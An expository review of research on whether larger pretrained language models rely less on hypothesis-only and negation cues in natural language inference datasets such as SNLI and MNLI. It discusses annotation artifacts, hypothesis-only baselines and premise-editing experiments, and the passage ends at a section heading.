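# Whether larger pretrained language models stop relying on hypothesis-only and negation cues

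## The inference task, its misleading cues and the question about size

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. A system labels the pair entailment if an ordinary reader who accepted the premise would take the hypothesis to be true, contradiction if the reader would take it to be false, and neutral if the premise doesn't settle the question. This standard is looser than logical proof. NLI became a common test of language understanding because it requires little else. The system doesn't have to write anything or look anything up, so in principle the only hard part is understanding the two sentences.

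*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) lists three hypotheses for a premise from a widely used dataset: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailment is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." In the neutral hypothesis, the woman sells her sticks "to help provide for her family", a motive that isn't in the premise. The contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

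A reader could guess these labels fairly well from the hypothesis alone. In this dataset, "not" appears more often in contradictions, a stated purpose more often in neutral hypotheses, and a vague count such as "at least three" more often in entailments. A cue is a surface feature like these that correlates with a label in the training data. A model that relies on cues can score well on the usual tests without making the inference.

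Researchers documented the problem in 2018, when a large language model had a few hundred million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). By late 2026, tens of billions are common. Larger models might rely on cues less, because they handle meaning better and have been trained on many sentences in which "never" does not signal a contradiction. They might also be better at finding whatever predicts the label, including cues. The experiments on this question test different things, and their results do not all agree.

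### How the datasets acquired their cues

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which holds 570,152 sentence pairs. The hypotheses came from about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones became the hypotheses. The three labels are balanced by design because workers wrote one caption of each kind.

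In the instructions' example, the caption was "Two dogs are running through a field". The true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch".

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, followed the same procedure for MultiNLI (MNLI), a set of 433,000 pairs. They took premises from ten genres of English, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations, and 387 annotators wrote the hypotheses. The training data covers five of the genres. Test items from those five form the "matched" set, and test items from the other five form the "mismatched" set.

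Someone who has to write a false sentence quickly will often deny something. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, gives the example of a premise about a boy in a large pool and the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool". An easy way to write a true sentence is to make the premise less specific. Gururangan and colleagues found that "dog" becomes "animal", "guitar" becomes "instrument", exact numbers become "some" or "at least", and men and women become people. A sentence that might be true needs a detail that can't be confirmed or ruled out from the premise, so workers added adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", or a reason or purpose for an action. Gururangan and colleagues used the term annotation artifacts for these patterns, which result from how a dataset was written and predict the label without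 the intended inference.

The worked example probably made some of this worse, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, all of which became cues in SNLI. Its false sentence has no negation, though, so the habit of contradicting with "nobody" and "no" seems to have come from the workers themselves.

A hypothesis's length also helps predict its label. Gururangan and colleagues report that half of SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. This suggests that some workers wrote true sentences by deleting words from the premise.

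The labels can be correct despite these cues. When Bowman and colleagues had four more workers relabel about a tenth of SNLI, at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", for example, does contradict its premise. The cues come from the distribution of labels, since too few negated hypotheses follow from their premises and too few vague ones contradict them.

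The problem remains when language models write the hypotheses instead of the workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested three datasets made this way, and classifiers could again predict many labels without the premise.

### What the 2018 studies found

To test for such cues, researchers train a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises, and measure its accuracy on new hypotheses. If the hypotheses contained no information about the labels, the classifier could do no better than the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

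Gururangan and colleagues ran this test with fastText, a simple text classifier that uses only the words and two-word sequences in a text. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI test items correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%.

At the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a small neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. They sorted the datasets into three groups by origin. In "elicited" sets, such as SNLI, people wrote the hypotheses on request. In "judged" sets, people only labelled pairs that already existed or that a program had assembled. "Recast" sets were converted automatically from data for other language tasks.

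| Dataset | Origin | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Majority baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MNLI (matched, development set) | elicited | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | recast | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | judged | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | judged | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | recast | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | judged | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| DPR | recast | 50.0 | 50.0 |
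| MPE | judged | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The hypothesis-only classifier beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets, with by far the largest gain on SNLI. It also gained 21 points on SPR, which was generated from templates, so people writing hypotheses to order are not the only source of cues. On SPR, the classifier also beat the best published result for systems that had both sentences, which was 80.6%.

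Poliak and colleagues note that a classifier without premises might succeed through statistical quirks of the dataset or through background knowledge, because some sentences are unlikely to be true of any scene. Accuracy alone does not distinguish between the two. If a larger model knows more about the world, it could therefore score higher on hypotheses alone without having learned any more quirks.

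### Measuring how closely a word is tied to a label

The simplest measure is a conditional probability, which Poliak and colleagues define as

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

With three balanced labels, the probability of each label given an uninformative word is about 0.33, and a word that always occurs with the same label gives that label a probability of 1. Ranking words by this probability alone would fill the top of the list with words that occur only once or twice. Gururangan and colleagues instead used pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between how often a word and a label occur together and how often they would by chance. They added 100 to every count to lower the scores of rare words. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction by this measure.

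Román Jaimes went through the SNLI training data again in December 2025, this time with two-word sequences. An older score, local mutual information, multiplies the strength of the tie by the number of co-occurrences, and its top entry for contradiction is the useless "in the", which is simply very common. Román Jaimes replaced the count with its logarithm:

score(word, label) = log count(word, label) × log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

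"Nobody is" now comes first. It occurs 1,784 times, always in a hypothesis that is a contradiction. The natural logarithm of 1,784 is about 7.5 and that of 1/0.33 is about 1.1, and multiplying them gives a score a little over 8. "In the" occurs 33,127 times but has a probability of only 0.42, so its score is near 2.

The phrase "nobody is" never appears in SNLI entailments because very few premises could support it. The premises are photo captions, which annotators treat as full accounts of the scene. These captions nearly always mention somebody or something and hardly ever report an absence.

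"Nobody is" perfectly predicts contradiction but covers only about 1% of the roughly 183,000 contradictions in SNLI's training data. "Is sleeping" is less reliable, at 0.86, but occurs twice as often, because sleep is incompatible with most of what people do in photographs. "A cat" is also on the list (0.85), presumably because so many of the photographs show dogs. The leading sequence is "a human" (0.93) for entailment and "tall human" (1.00) for neutral. A model that stopped relying on negation words could therefore still use many other cues. Negation words are still prominent, though. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top contradiction features of its hypothesis-only model.

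Negation is less closely associated with contradiction in MNLI than in SNLI. Williams and colleagues found negation in 31% of MNLI development items, against 5% in SNLI, and 48% of the MNLI items with negation are contradictions. Their count seems to cover negation in either sentence, so it may understate the link between negation in the hypothesis and contradiction. Even so, MNLI contains many counterexamples (items whose label goes against the cue), while the SNLI training data contain none for "nobody is". A result about negation on one dataset may therefore not hold on the other.

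### The models and their sizes

Nearly all the models in this debate are transformers, a type of neural network that computes a vector for each word from the words around it. An encoder uses the words on both sides and is suited to classifying text. A decoder uses only the words to the left, so it can generate text one word at a time.

A model is first pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, hid 15% of the word pieces in books and Wikipedia articles and trained an encoder to fill them in. They also trained it to recognise whether one passage followed another. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task. For NLI, the premise and hypothesis are entered as a single sequence with a separator between them, and a new output layer turns one of the resulting vectors into probabilities for the three labels. This layer has only 3 × 768 weights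 in BERT-base, but fine-tuning also adjusts all the other parameters, using the labelled pairs. Fine-tuned this way, BERT-base reached 84.6% accuracy on the matched MNLI test set in 2018, and BERT-large reached 86.7%.

Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user gives a pretrained decoder the two sentences and an instruction to answer in one word, then takes the label word with the highest probability as the prediction. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) reports a score of 89.3% on the matched MNLI development set by prompting alone, using OLMo 3 32B, a model with openly available training data.

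| Model | Type | Parameters | Usual method for NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder | 110 million | fine-tuning |
| BERT-large | encoder | 340 million | fine-tuning |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 355 million | fine-tuning |
| DeBERTa-large | encoder | 406 million | fine-tuning |
| T5-large | encoder and decoder | 738 million | fine-tuning |
| OLMo 3 7B | decoder | 7 billion | prompting |
| Qwen3.8-27B | decoder | 27 billion | prompting |
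| OLMo 3 32B | decoder | 32 billion | prompting |

The counts for RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5 are those in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023).

The models in this table differ in several ways besides size. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture but dropped the task of recognising consecutive passages and trained for longer, on more than 160 gigabytes of text compared with BERT's 16. RoBERTa-large is about 4% bigger than BERT-large, so size is unlikely to explain any lower reliance on a cue. The effect of size is easier to isolate within a family, by comparing BERT-base with BERT-large, or OLMo 3 7B with OLMo 3 32B, which were trained on the same data.

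The step from fine-tuning to prompting is a bigger change still. A fine-tuned encoder has been trained on hundreds of thousands of SNLI or MNLI items in which negation helped to predict the label, so its training rewarded using that cue. A prompted model has had no such training for the test. If it treats "never" as a sign of contradiction, it must have learned to do so from its earlier training, whose contents are often unknown, or from examples in the prompt. A fall in reliance on negation between BERT and a prompted model of 2026 could therefore reflect the change in method as much as the 300-fold difference in size.

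### Three questions inside "abandoning a cue"

The claim that larger models abandon a cue runs together three questions that need separate evidence.

Counting shows whether a cue is in the data and requires no model. In SNLI, "Nobody is" marks contradictions regardless of which model is trained on the dataset or how large that model is.

Hypothesis-only classifiers show whether a model can use the cue, since they have little else to rely on. A high score shows that the hypotheses contain usable information and that this kind of model can extract it. A score that rises with size is not evidence that larger models ignore premises when they have them.

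"Reliance" here means the extent to which a full-input model, one that receives both sentences, depends on the cue for its answer. Ordinary test items reveal little about this. When the premise describes the boy in the pool and the hypothesis is "Nobody is in a pool", a model that compares the sentences answers contradiction, and so does a model that reacts to "nobody". Changing the premise to "The hotel pool is empty" makes entailment the correct label. The first model then answers entailment, while the second still answers contradiction.

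The early work moved quickly from the second of these questions to the third. Gururangan and colleagues found that full-input models did much worse on the items their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, and concluded that such models "rely heavily" on artifacts. The suspicion is reasonable, but those items may also be harder for other reasons, and the models predate BERT.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, challenged the inference by editing premises so that the correct label changed. They found that RoBERTa-base could often follow the premise despite a strong cue in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets, with less reassuring results. It found that full-input models may still rely on part of the input, depending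 on the task and the data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis make a related point about the models of 2026. If a benchmark gives the same score to a system that uses cues and to one that reasons from the premise to the hypothesis, a high score cannot show which method a model uses, and the presence of cues does not prove that the model fails to understand.

### The retained share

Many of the experiments change the input and record how far accuracy falls. Raw falls are hard to compare when models start from different levels, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use the share of above-chance performance that survives:

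R = 100 × (changed score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

Chance accuracy is one divided by the number of labels, or 33.3% for three-way NLI. Suppose one model scores 90% on normal input and 60% on altered input. Its retained share is 100 × (60 − 33.3) / (90 − 33.3), or about 47. If a weaker model drops from 60% to 45%, it loses half as many points, but its retained share is slightly lower, at about 44. A retained share of 100 means no loss, 0 means accuracy fell to chance, and a negative value means it fell below chance.

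The formula can use a score other than plain accuracy. Altered input can lead a prompted model to give almost every example the same label, which lowers accuracy by more than the lost information would explain. When they have the model's answer probabilities, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest.

The interpretation of R depends on what the change removed. Removing the premise leaves every cue in the hypothesis, so a high R shows how far the model can get on the hypothesis alone. Deleting the negation words removes the cue itself, but it also changes what the sentence means. Even a model that understood the pair perfectly would then change many of its answers, so a low R doesn't prove that the model relied on the cue.

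## What hypothesis-only classifiers measure as models grow

Removing the premise is one of the easiest experiments on cues, and researchers have repeated it with each new kind of model. Hypothesis-only scores have risen by only a few points since 2018.

### Accuracy by model

The first hypothesis-only classifiers were small. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, and Poliak and colleagues used InferSent, a recurrent network that compresses a sentence into one vector. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, used a simpler approach, giving a classifier only a record of which known cues occurred in the hypothesis. In one version the cues were single words, and in the other they were patterns of up to three words with gaps allowed, such as "A" followed two words later by "outdoors". Each cue had to occur in at least 50 training items and appear with one label more than half the time.

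The next hypothesis-only classifiers used pretrained encoders. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) fine-tuned BERT on SNLI hypotheses, and Srikanth and Rudinger did the same with RoBERTa-base. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) covered both SNLI and MNLI, apparently with the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports a RoBERTa classifier trained on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses together. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar and colleagues) compared the base and large versions of six model families on MNLI. The best of the twelve models was T5-1.1-large, which was pretrained only on unlabelled text.

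| Hypothesis-only classifier | SNLI (%) | MNLI, matched (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 34.3 | 35.4 | Liu and colleagues, *HypoNLI* |
| Single-word cues | 60.2 | 49.8 | Liu and colleagues, *HypoNLI* |
| Patterns of up to three words | 64.4 | 52.9 | Liu and colleagues, *HypoNLI* |
| fastText | 67.0 | 53.9 | Gururangan and colleagues |
| InferSent | 69.0 | 55.5 | Poliak and colleagues |
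| RoBERTa-base | 70 | – | Srikanth and Rudinger |
| BERT | 70.1 | – | Feng and colleagues |
| BERT (probably large) | 71.5 | 59.7 | Le Bras and colleagues |
| RoBERTa (probably large) | 72.0 | 60.3 | Le Bras and colleagues |
| RoBERTa, trained on both datasets | 71.8 | 62.0 | *Adversarial NLI* |
| T5-1.1-large | – | 61.7 | Elazar and colleagues |

On SNLI, most of the gain over the majority baseline came before pretrained encoders. The best score in the table is 37.7 points above the baseline, and fastText was already 32.7 points above it. Pretrained encoders added more on MNLI, where fastText gained 18.5 points and the best encoder gained 26.6. One plausible reason is that MNLI's cues depend less on single words.

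It is hard to say how much of the later rise comes from model size. RoBERTa-large has roughly three times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base and scores about two points higher on SNLI, but the two scores come from different studies with different training settings. Srikanth and Rudinger used the test set, and Le Bras and colleagues used the development set. The amount of training data matters about as much. When Le Bras and colleagues randomly cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, RoBERTa fell from 72.0% to 70.4% and BERT from 71.5% to 70.1%. With just under 10,000 evaluation items, sampling error is nearly a point in either direction, so the half-point gap between BERT and RoBERTa means little.

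On this evidence, the scores level off at about 72% on SNLI and 60 to 62% on MNLI, and tripling the size of an encoder adds two points at most. However, these results date from 2018 to 2023, and the largest classifier in the table has fewer than a billion parameters. A trained classifier with tens of billions might do better.

### Two scores that don't fit

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, from 2026, used ELECTRA-small, an encoder with 14 million parameters. The abstract gives its hypothesis-only accuracy on SNLI as 57.7%, but the results table gives 45.8%. Both figures are lower than what Liu and colleagues got from single-word cues. The dataset is the same, so the hypotheses are no less informative, and the same encoder reached 89.3% with both sentences. Too little training is a plausible cause, since the table lists 0.2 hours for the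 hypothesis-only model and 3.2 hours for the full-input one, and shorter inputs would explain only some of that difference. The result shows that a badly fitted classifier can miss cues that a simple one finds, but it isn't evidence of how hypothesis-only accuracy changes with model size.

The other outlier is far too high. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone and report 90.1% accuracy on the matched MNLI set and 90.0% on the mismatched set. They conclude that MNLI contains many more cues than earlier work had found. But in *Adversarial NLI*, RoBERTa scored 90.8% and 90.6% on these sets when given both the premise and the hypothesis. If the hypothesis-only result were right, the premise would add less than one percentage point of accuracy.

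Three other groups also tested RoBERTa on MNLI hypotheses, and none got more than 62%. Kavumba and colleagues' SNLI result, 71.9%, agrees with everyone else's. The most likely explanation for the MNLI discrepancy is an error in that run, such as premises left in the input. Kavumba and colleagues then used these classifiers to decide which MNLI items contain cues, so their later comparison of MNLI items with and without cues has the same problem.

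### The ceiling set by the data

Suppose that the same hypothesis turned up with many different premises, and that 60% of those pairs were contradictions, 25% neutral and 15% entailments. Without the premise, the best strategy is to answer contradiction every time, which is right in 60% of cases. No classifier can do better on that hypothesis, whatever its size, because the information that distinguishes the pairs is in the premises. Averaging over all hypotheses gives the best possible score:

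ceiling = average over hypotheses of [ max over labels of P(label | hypothesis) ]

These probabilities describe the process that produced the dataset, so neither they nor the ceiling can be calculated by counting labels in the dataset. A hypothesis that occurs only once, for example, would give its single label a probability of 1. Apart from sampling error, each trained classifier's accuracy is a lower bound on the ceiling, and a stronger classifier usually gives a tighter bound. This is how the SNLI score could rise from 60% with single-word cues to 72% with RoBERTa while the hypotheses stayed the same.

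Le Bras and colleagues define a related quantity, "representation bias", as the best accuracy on unseen items that a given family of models can reach from given features. A classifier restricted to single words has a lower maximum accuracy than one that uses BERT's vectors, and neither can exceed the ceiling set by the data. The encoders may have plateaued at 72% because they have nearly reached that ceiling, or because they share a limit that some other kind of model would exceed.

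### How little of the score negation explains

An invented example shows what a single cue can contribute. In a set of 1,000 hypotheses with balanced labels, 100 contain a negation word, and 70 of those are contradictions.

| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With negation | 70 | 15 | 15 | 100 |
| Without negation | 264 | 318 | 318 | 900 |
| Total | 334 | 333 | 333 | 1,000 |

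A classifier that uses only this cue does best by answering contradiction for the first row, which gives 70 correct answers, and either entailment or neutral for the second, which gives 318. The total is 388 out of 1,000, or about 39%. Guessing without any cue gives about 33%, so negation adds between five and six points. A score of 67% is nearly 34 points above guessing, and negation accounts for about a sixth of that.

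Even a perfect cue would not raise the rule's accuracy much. If all 100 negated hypotheses were contradictions, the rule would get 100 + 333 of the 1,000 items right, or 43%. Low coverage limits the rule, since the cue helps very little with the other 900 items.

Williams and colleagues found negation in only 5% of SNLI items. Even if all of those were contradictions, a rule that labels negated items as contradictions and gives all other items a single different label would be only about 38% accurate. In MNLI, they found negation in 31% of items, and 48% of those were contradictions. The same rule would be about 40% accurate there if the other negated items were split evenly between the two remaining labels. Trained hypothesis-only classifiers score between 54% and 62% on MNLI.

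A hypothesis-only classifier could ignore negation and lose only a few points of accuracy, because other words also predict the label. *HypoNLI* found that in the SNLI training data, 91.0% of hypotheses with "vacation" are neutral and 78.8% of those with "outdoors" are entailments. Overall hypothesis-only accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether larger models handle "never" and "nobody" differently than smaller ones do.

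### Why a rising score doesn't mean more reliance

A rising score means that hypothesis-only models are getting better at extracting cues, but Elazar and colleagues point out that people worry about a different model, the one that sees the full input. Srikanth and Rudinger compare training on hypotheses alone to teaching a person the task with the relevant context removed. That person would have to learn the cues, but someone taught with complete examples might still learn to do the task properly.

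Their own RoBERTa-base models scored 70% with hypotheses alone and 91% with both sentences. On at least 21% of test items, the full-input model must be right where the hypothesis-only model is wrong, and for those items it needs something from the premise. The two scores don't show how it handles the other items, because a model could reach 91% either by comparing the sentences every time or by using the premise only when the hypothesis lacks a strong cue.

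Srikanth and Rudinger also compared the two models' confidence in the correct label on each item. The full-input model was generally more confident, so it was using the premise to some extent, although a model can use the premise and cues together. Srikanth and Rudinger describe partial-input baselines as "agnostic warning signs". Researchers still distinguish between whether a cue exists and whether a model uses it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which examines how AI judges assign blame for failures, cites Feng and colleagues for this distinction.

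As models grow, they could get better at extracting cues while relying on them less. A larger encoder may be better at finding cues in the hypothesis alone, but it may also be better at comparing the hypothesis with the premise, and would then need the cues less when given both.

### Why a low score doesn't clear a dataset

Feng and colleagues examined the opposite mistake, treating a hypothesis-only classifier's failure as proof that a dataset is sound. They built a version of SNLI in which each item appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is the word for that label. Each hypothesis is therefore equally likely to have any of the three labels, so no hypothesis-only classifier can beat chance (33.3%). A full-input model can still get every item right by copying the premise.

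A premise-only classifier would expose that trick, so they also built a version that hides the label from both. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and the pair of codes determines the label:

| Code in premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
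| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every code word occurs once with each label, so neither code predicts the label on its own. If the dataset contains only these nine combinations, a classifier that receives only one sentence can't beat chance, and a full-input model can memorise the table without understanding anything.

Feng and colleagues then looked for natural patterns of this kind in SNLI. They gave BERT the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise, and accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. With the extra word, BERT correctly classified about 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera. BERT predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone, but contradiction when given "camera" as well. The most similar training items were other captions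 of children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses about crying.

They count this as an artifact because the added word looks useless to a person. That is debatable, since people tend to smile at cameras, so the word is weak evidence about the scene as well as a quirk of the captions. Even so, BERT gained accuracy without access to the premise.

A low score can also mean that the classifier was too weak to find the cues. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose wrong answers were selected to defeat simpler classifiers, some of which received only part of the input. BERT, with the full input, then solved it easily. The more serious problem for comparing model sizes is that a larger model could switch from hypothesis cues to patterns that span the two sentences, such as word overlap, and a hypothesis-only score would not detect the change.

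### Prompted models given only the hypothesis

The classifiers so far all learned from thousands of labelled hypotheses. With the large models of 2026, researchers often prompt the model without the premise instead. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) did this to check a new dataset of 2,160 items about Southeast Asian culture. GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences under rules meant to prevent cues, and native speakers reviewed them. The rules banned contradictions made by merely adding "not" and words such as "might" in neutral hypotheses, and they required the hypotheses for one premise to differ in length by at most four words.

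Hypotheses written by language models can carry stronger cues than those written by people. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses correctly labelled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses, a higher share than on SNLI itself.

Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, scored 86.8 on the English version of SEA-NLI's normal set when given the premise and hypothesis, and 20.9 when given the hypothesis alone. On the hard set, it scored 76.5 and 23.3. Chomphooyod and colleagues compare the hypothesis-only scores with a random baseline of 33.3 and conclude that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts.

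These scores are weighted F1, not accuracy. F1 combines precision (how many of the model's answers of a given label are right) with recall (how many items with that label it finds), and the weighted version averages the result over the labels. If a model answers neutral to every item in a balanced set with three labels, its accuracy is 33.3%. For neutral, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5. F1 is zero for the other two labels, so the average is 0.5 / 3 = 0.167, or 16.7 on a 100-point scale. A score of 20.9 could therefore come from a model with chance accuracy and a strong preference for one answer. Neutral would be a sensible preference, since without a premise nothing supports or contradicts the hypothesis.

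If accuracy really was below chance, the filtering might be responsible. Chomphooyod and colleagues removed or rewrote items that a word-based classifier or a DeBERTa model labelled correctly. This tends to leave items whose familiar cues suggest the wrong label, so a model that followed those cues could do worse than random guessing.

The test shows that Gemma, with this prompt, could not get its high scores from the hypotheses alone. It can't show that the hypotheses are free of cues, because Gemma had no chance to learn which features go with which label in this dataset. *Adversarial NLI* illustrates the difference with a dataset that people wrote over three rounds to fool existing models. A RoBERTa classifier trained on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds, but 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% when the training data also included hypotheses from the new dataset.

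Some cues are specific to one source. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that the capitalised word "There" is a sign of entailment in hypotheses written by language models, but not in SNLI. A model that had learned only the cues in SNLI would miss this one.

SEA-NLI's own checks suggest that its hypotheses still contain some information about the labels. Chomphooyod and colleagues tried a rule that labels the longest hypotheses entailment, the middle ones contradiction and the shortest neutral. It scored 39.0 on the normal set in English, nearly twice Gemma's 20.9. On the hard set it scored 54.0, partly because that set contains more entailments. Measuring how much more label information the hypotheses contain would require training a classifier on them, and 2,160 items is a small dataset for that.

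## Editing the premise to see whether models read it

A more direct test of reliance changes the premise so that a different label becomes correct, as in the earlier example of the empty hotel pool. Researchers have rewritten premises themselves, paid crowdworkers to rewrite them, and swapped in random premises, and the results depend heavily on the method.

### Six hundred hand-edited items

Srikanth and Rudinger edited 600 test items, half of them from SNLI. To find items likely to contain cues, they ran a hypothesis-only RoBERTa-base and a fastText model that received both sentences but used only word sequences of up to four words. An item qualified if either model labelled it correctly. For SNLI, they drew 50 items for each of the six possible label changes, and one of the two researchers rewrote the premises by hand.

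In one item, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise has the girl walking an ox in a green field, so the label is contradiction. A model might predict contradiction without the premise, since few photographs show anyone riding an ox in a desert. In the edited premise, the girl "sits on an ox carrying her through the middle of the Sahara", so the hypothesis follows. To change its prediction to entailment, a model has to connect being carried by an ox with riding it, and the Sahara with a desert.

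The full-input RoBERTa-base had trained only on ordinary SNLI items. Its accuracy on the edited ones was as follows:

| Original label | New label: entailment (%) | New label: neutral (%) | New label: contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

The average is 73%, compared with 91% on the normal test set. These figures come from the best of five training runs, so a typical run would probably score a little lower. People also disagree on some of the edited items. When the other researcher relabelled them without seeing the intended labels, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.78. With three equally common labels, that means agreement on about 85% of items.

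The fastText model got only 16% of the edited SNLI items right, about half of chance. The score is low partly because the selection favored items whose original versions the model had labeled correctly. Still, it shows that the edits didn't add obvious words that give away the new label.

The other 300 items test defeasible inference, in which a third sentence makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. For example, the premise describes a concert with the audience in the dark, the hypothesis puts the concert at night, and the third sentence mentions blackout curtains. This makes the hypothesis less likely, since the curtains would explain the darkness in daytime. Srikanth and Rudinger changed "at night" to "during the day", so that the third sentence made the hypothesis more likely. RoBERTa-base got 75% to 76% of these edited items right, compared with 82% of normal items and 50% expected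 by chance.

### When a neutral hypothesis becomes an entailment

The 73% average supports Srikanth and Rudinger's view that a high hypothesis-only score is only a warning sign. A model that ignored the premise would correctly label only the few items where the hypothesis alone already suggested the new label.

The "they don't" in the paper's title is stronger than the results support. The paper reports that accuracy on the edited items was consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% (21 of 50) on items where the edit changed the correct label from neutral to entailment. The model still answered neutral on many of these items. With 50 items, the margin of error is about 14 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 34-point gap to the next-lowest result.

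The model might be relying on cues here, since purposes and added details in a hypothesis are associated with the neutral label in SNLI. But these items may also be harder. A premise entails a hypothesis only if it supports every detail, and a motive such as providing for one's family is hard to establish without stating it. The contradictions that became entailments also needed full support, and the model got 90% of those right, so the change to entailment can't explain all of the difficulty. Separating the two explanations would require hypotheses with the same kinds of detail but no association with the neutral label, which the set lacks.

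The results look more encouraging for negation. Most negated SNLI hypotheses are contradictions, and RoBERTa-base averaged 84% on items that were originally contradictions, higher than on items with either of the other two original labels. However, Srikanth and Rudinger don't report how many of those hypotheses contained a negation word, and the ox example has none.

### Crowdworkers' edits and a weaker result

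Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had already tried a larger version of this test in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They sampled SNLI items at random, without looking for cues, and paid crowdworkers to rewrite each premise twice, once for each of the other two labels. Three other workers checked each pair. About 9% of the data failed these checks, and the final test set had 800 pairs with edited premises.

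The design makes the score of a hypothesis-only classifier predictable. If the classifier was right about the original item, its unchanged answer is wrong for both edited versions. If it was wrong, its answer matches exactly one of the two. A classifier with accuracy a on the original items should therefore score

accuracy on edited premises = (1 − a) / 2

Kaushik and colleagues trained a recurrent network on hypotheses alone, and it scored 69.0% on the original examples. The formula predicts 15.5% on the examples with edited premises, and the network scored 15.4%.

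BERT-base, trained on about 500,000 pairs with both sentences visible, fell from 90.4% to 54.3% accuracy, keeping about 37% of its above-chance accuracy. RoBERTa-base kept 69% on the hand-edited SNLI items. Size can't explain the difference, because the models have 110 and 125 million parameters. RoBERTa's longer pretraining or differences in the edits might explain it.

Some of the crowdworkers' edits are debatable. One puts a man on a riverbank "with only a camera", which is supposed to contradict the hypothesis "He is fishing". In another, a laughing man is in front of a chair instead of a grill, so it no longer follows that he is outside. A model can fail on items like these because the inference is unusual, even if it uses the whole premise.

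Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit the hypotheses of the same items and leave the premises alone, which provides a partial control for this. BERT-base scored 74.3% on the edited hypotheses, 20 points higher than on the edited premises. The hypothesis-only network scored 53.2% on the edited hypotheses, so they often contained cues that pointed to the new label. BERT-base did much better when the cues agreed with the correct answer than when they opposed it, as a model that partly relies on cues would. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of edits could still account for some of the gap.

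More SNLI training did not make BERT-base more dependent on the hypothesis. With 1,670 training pairs, it scored 39.7% on the edited premises, a retained share of 16. The retained share rose to 25 with 8,300 pairs and to 37 with the full training set.

### Contrast sets and the choice of editor

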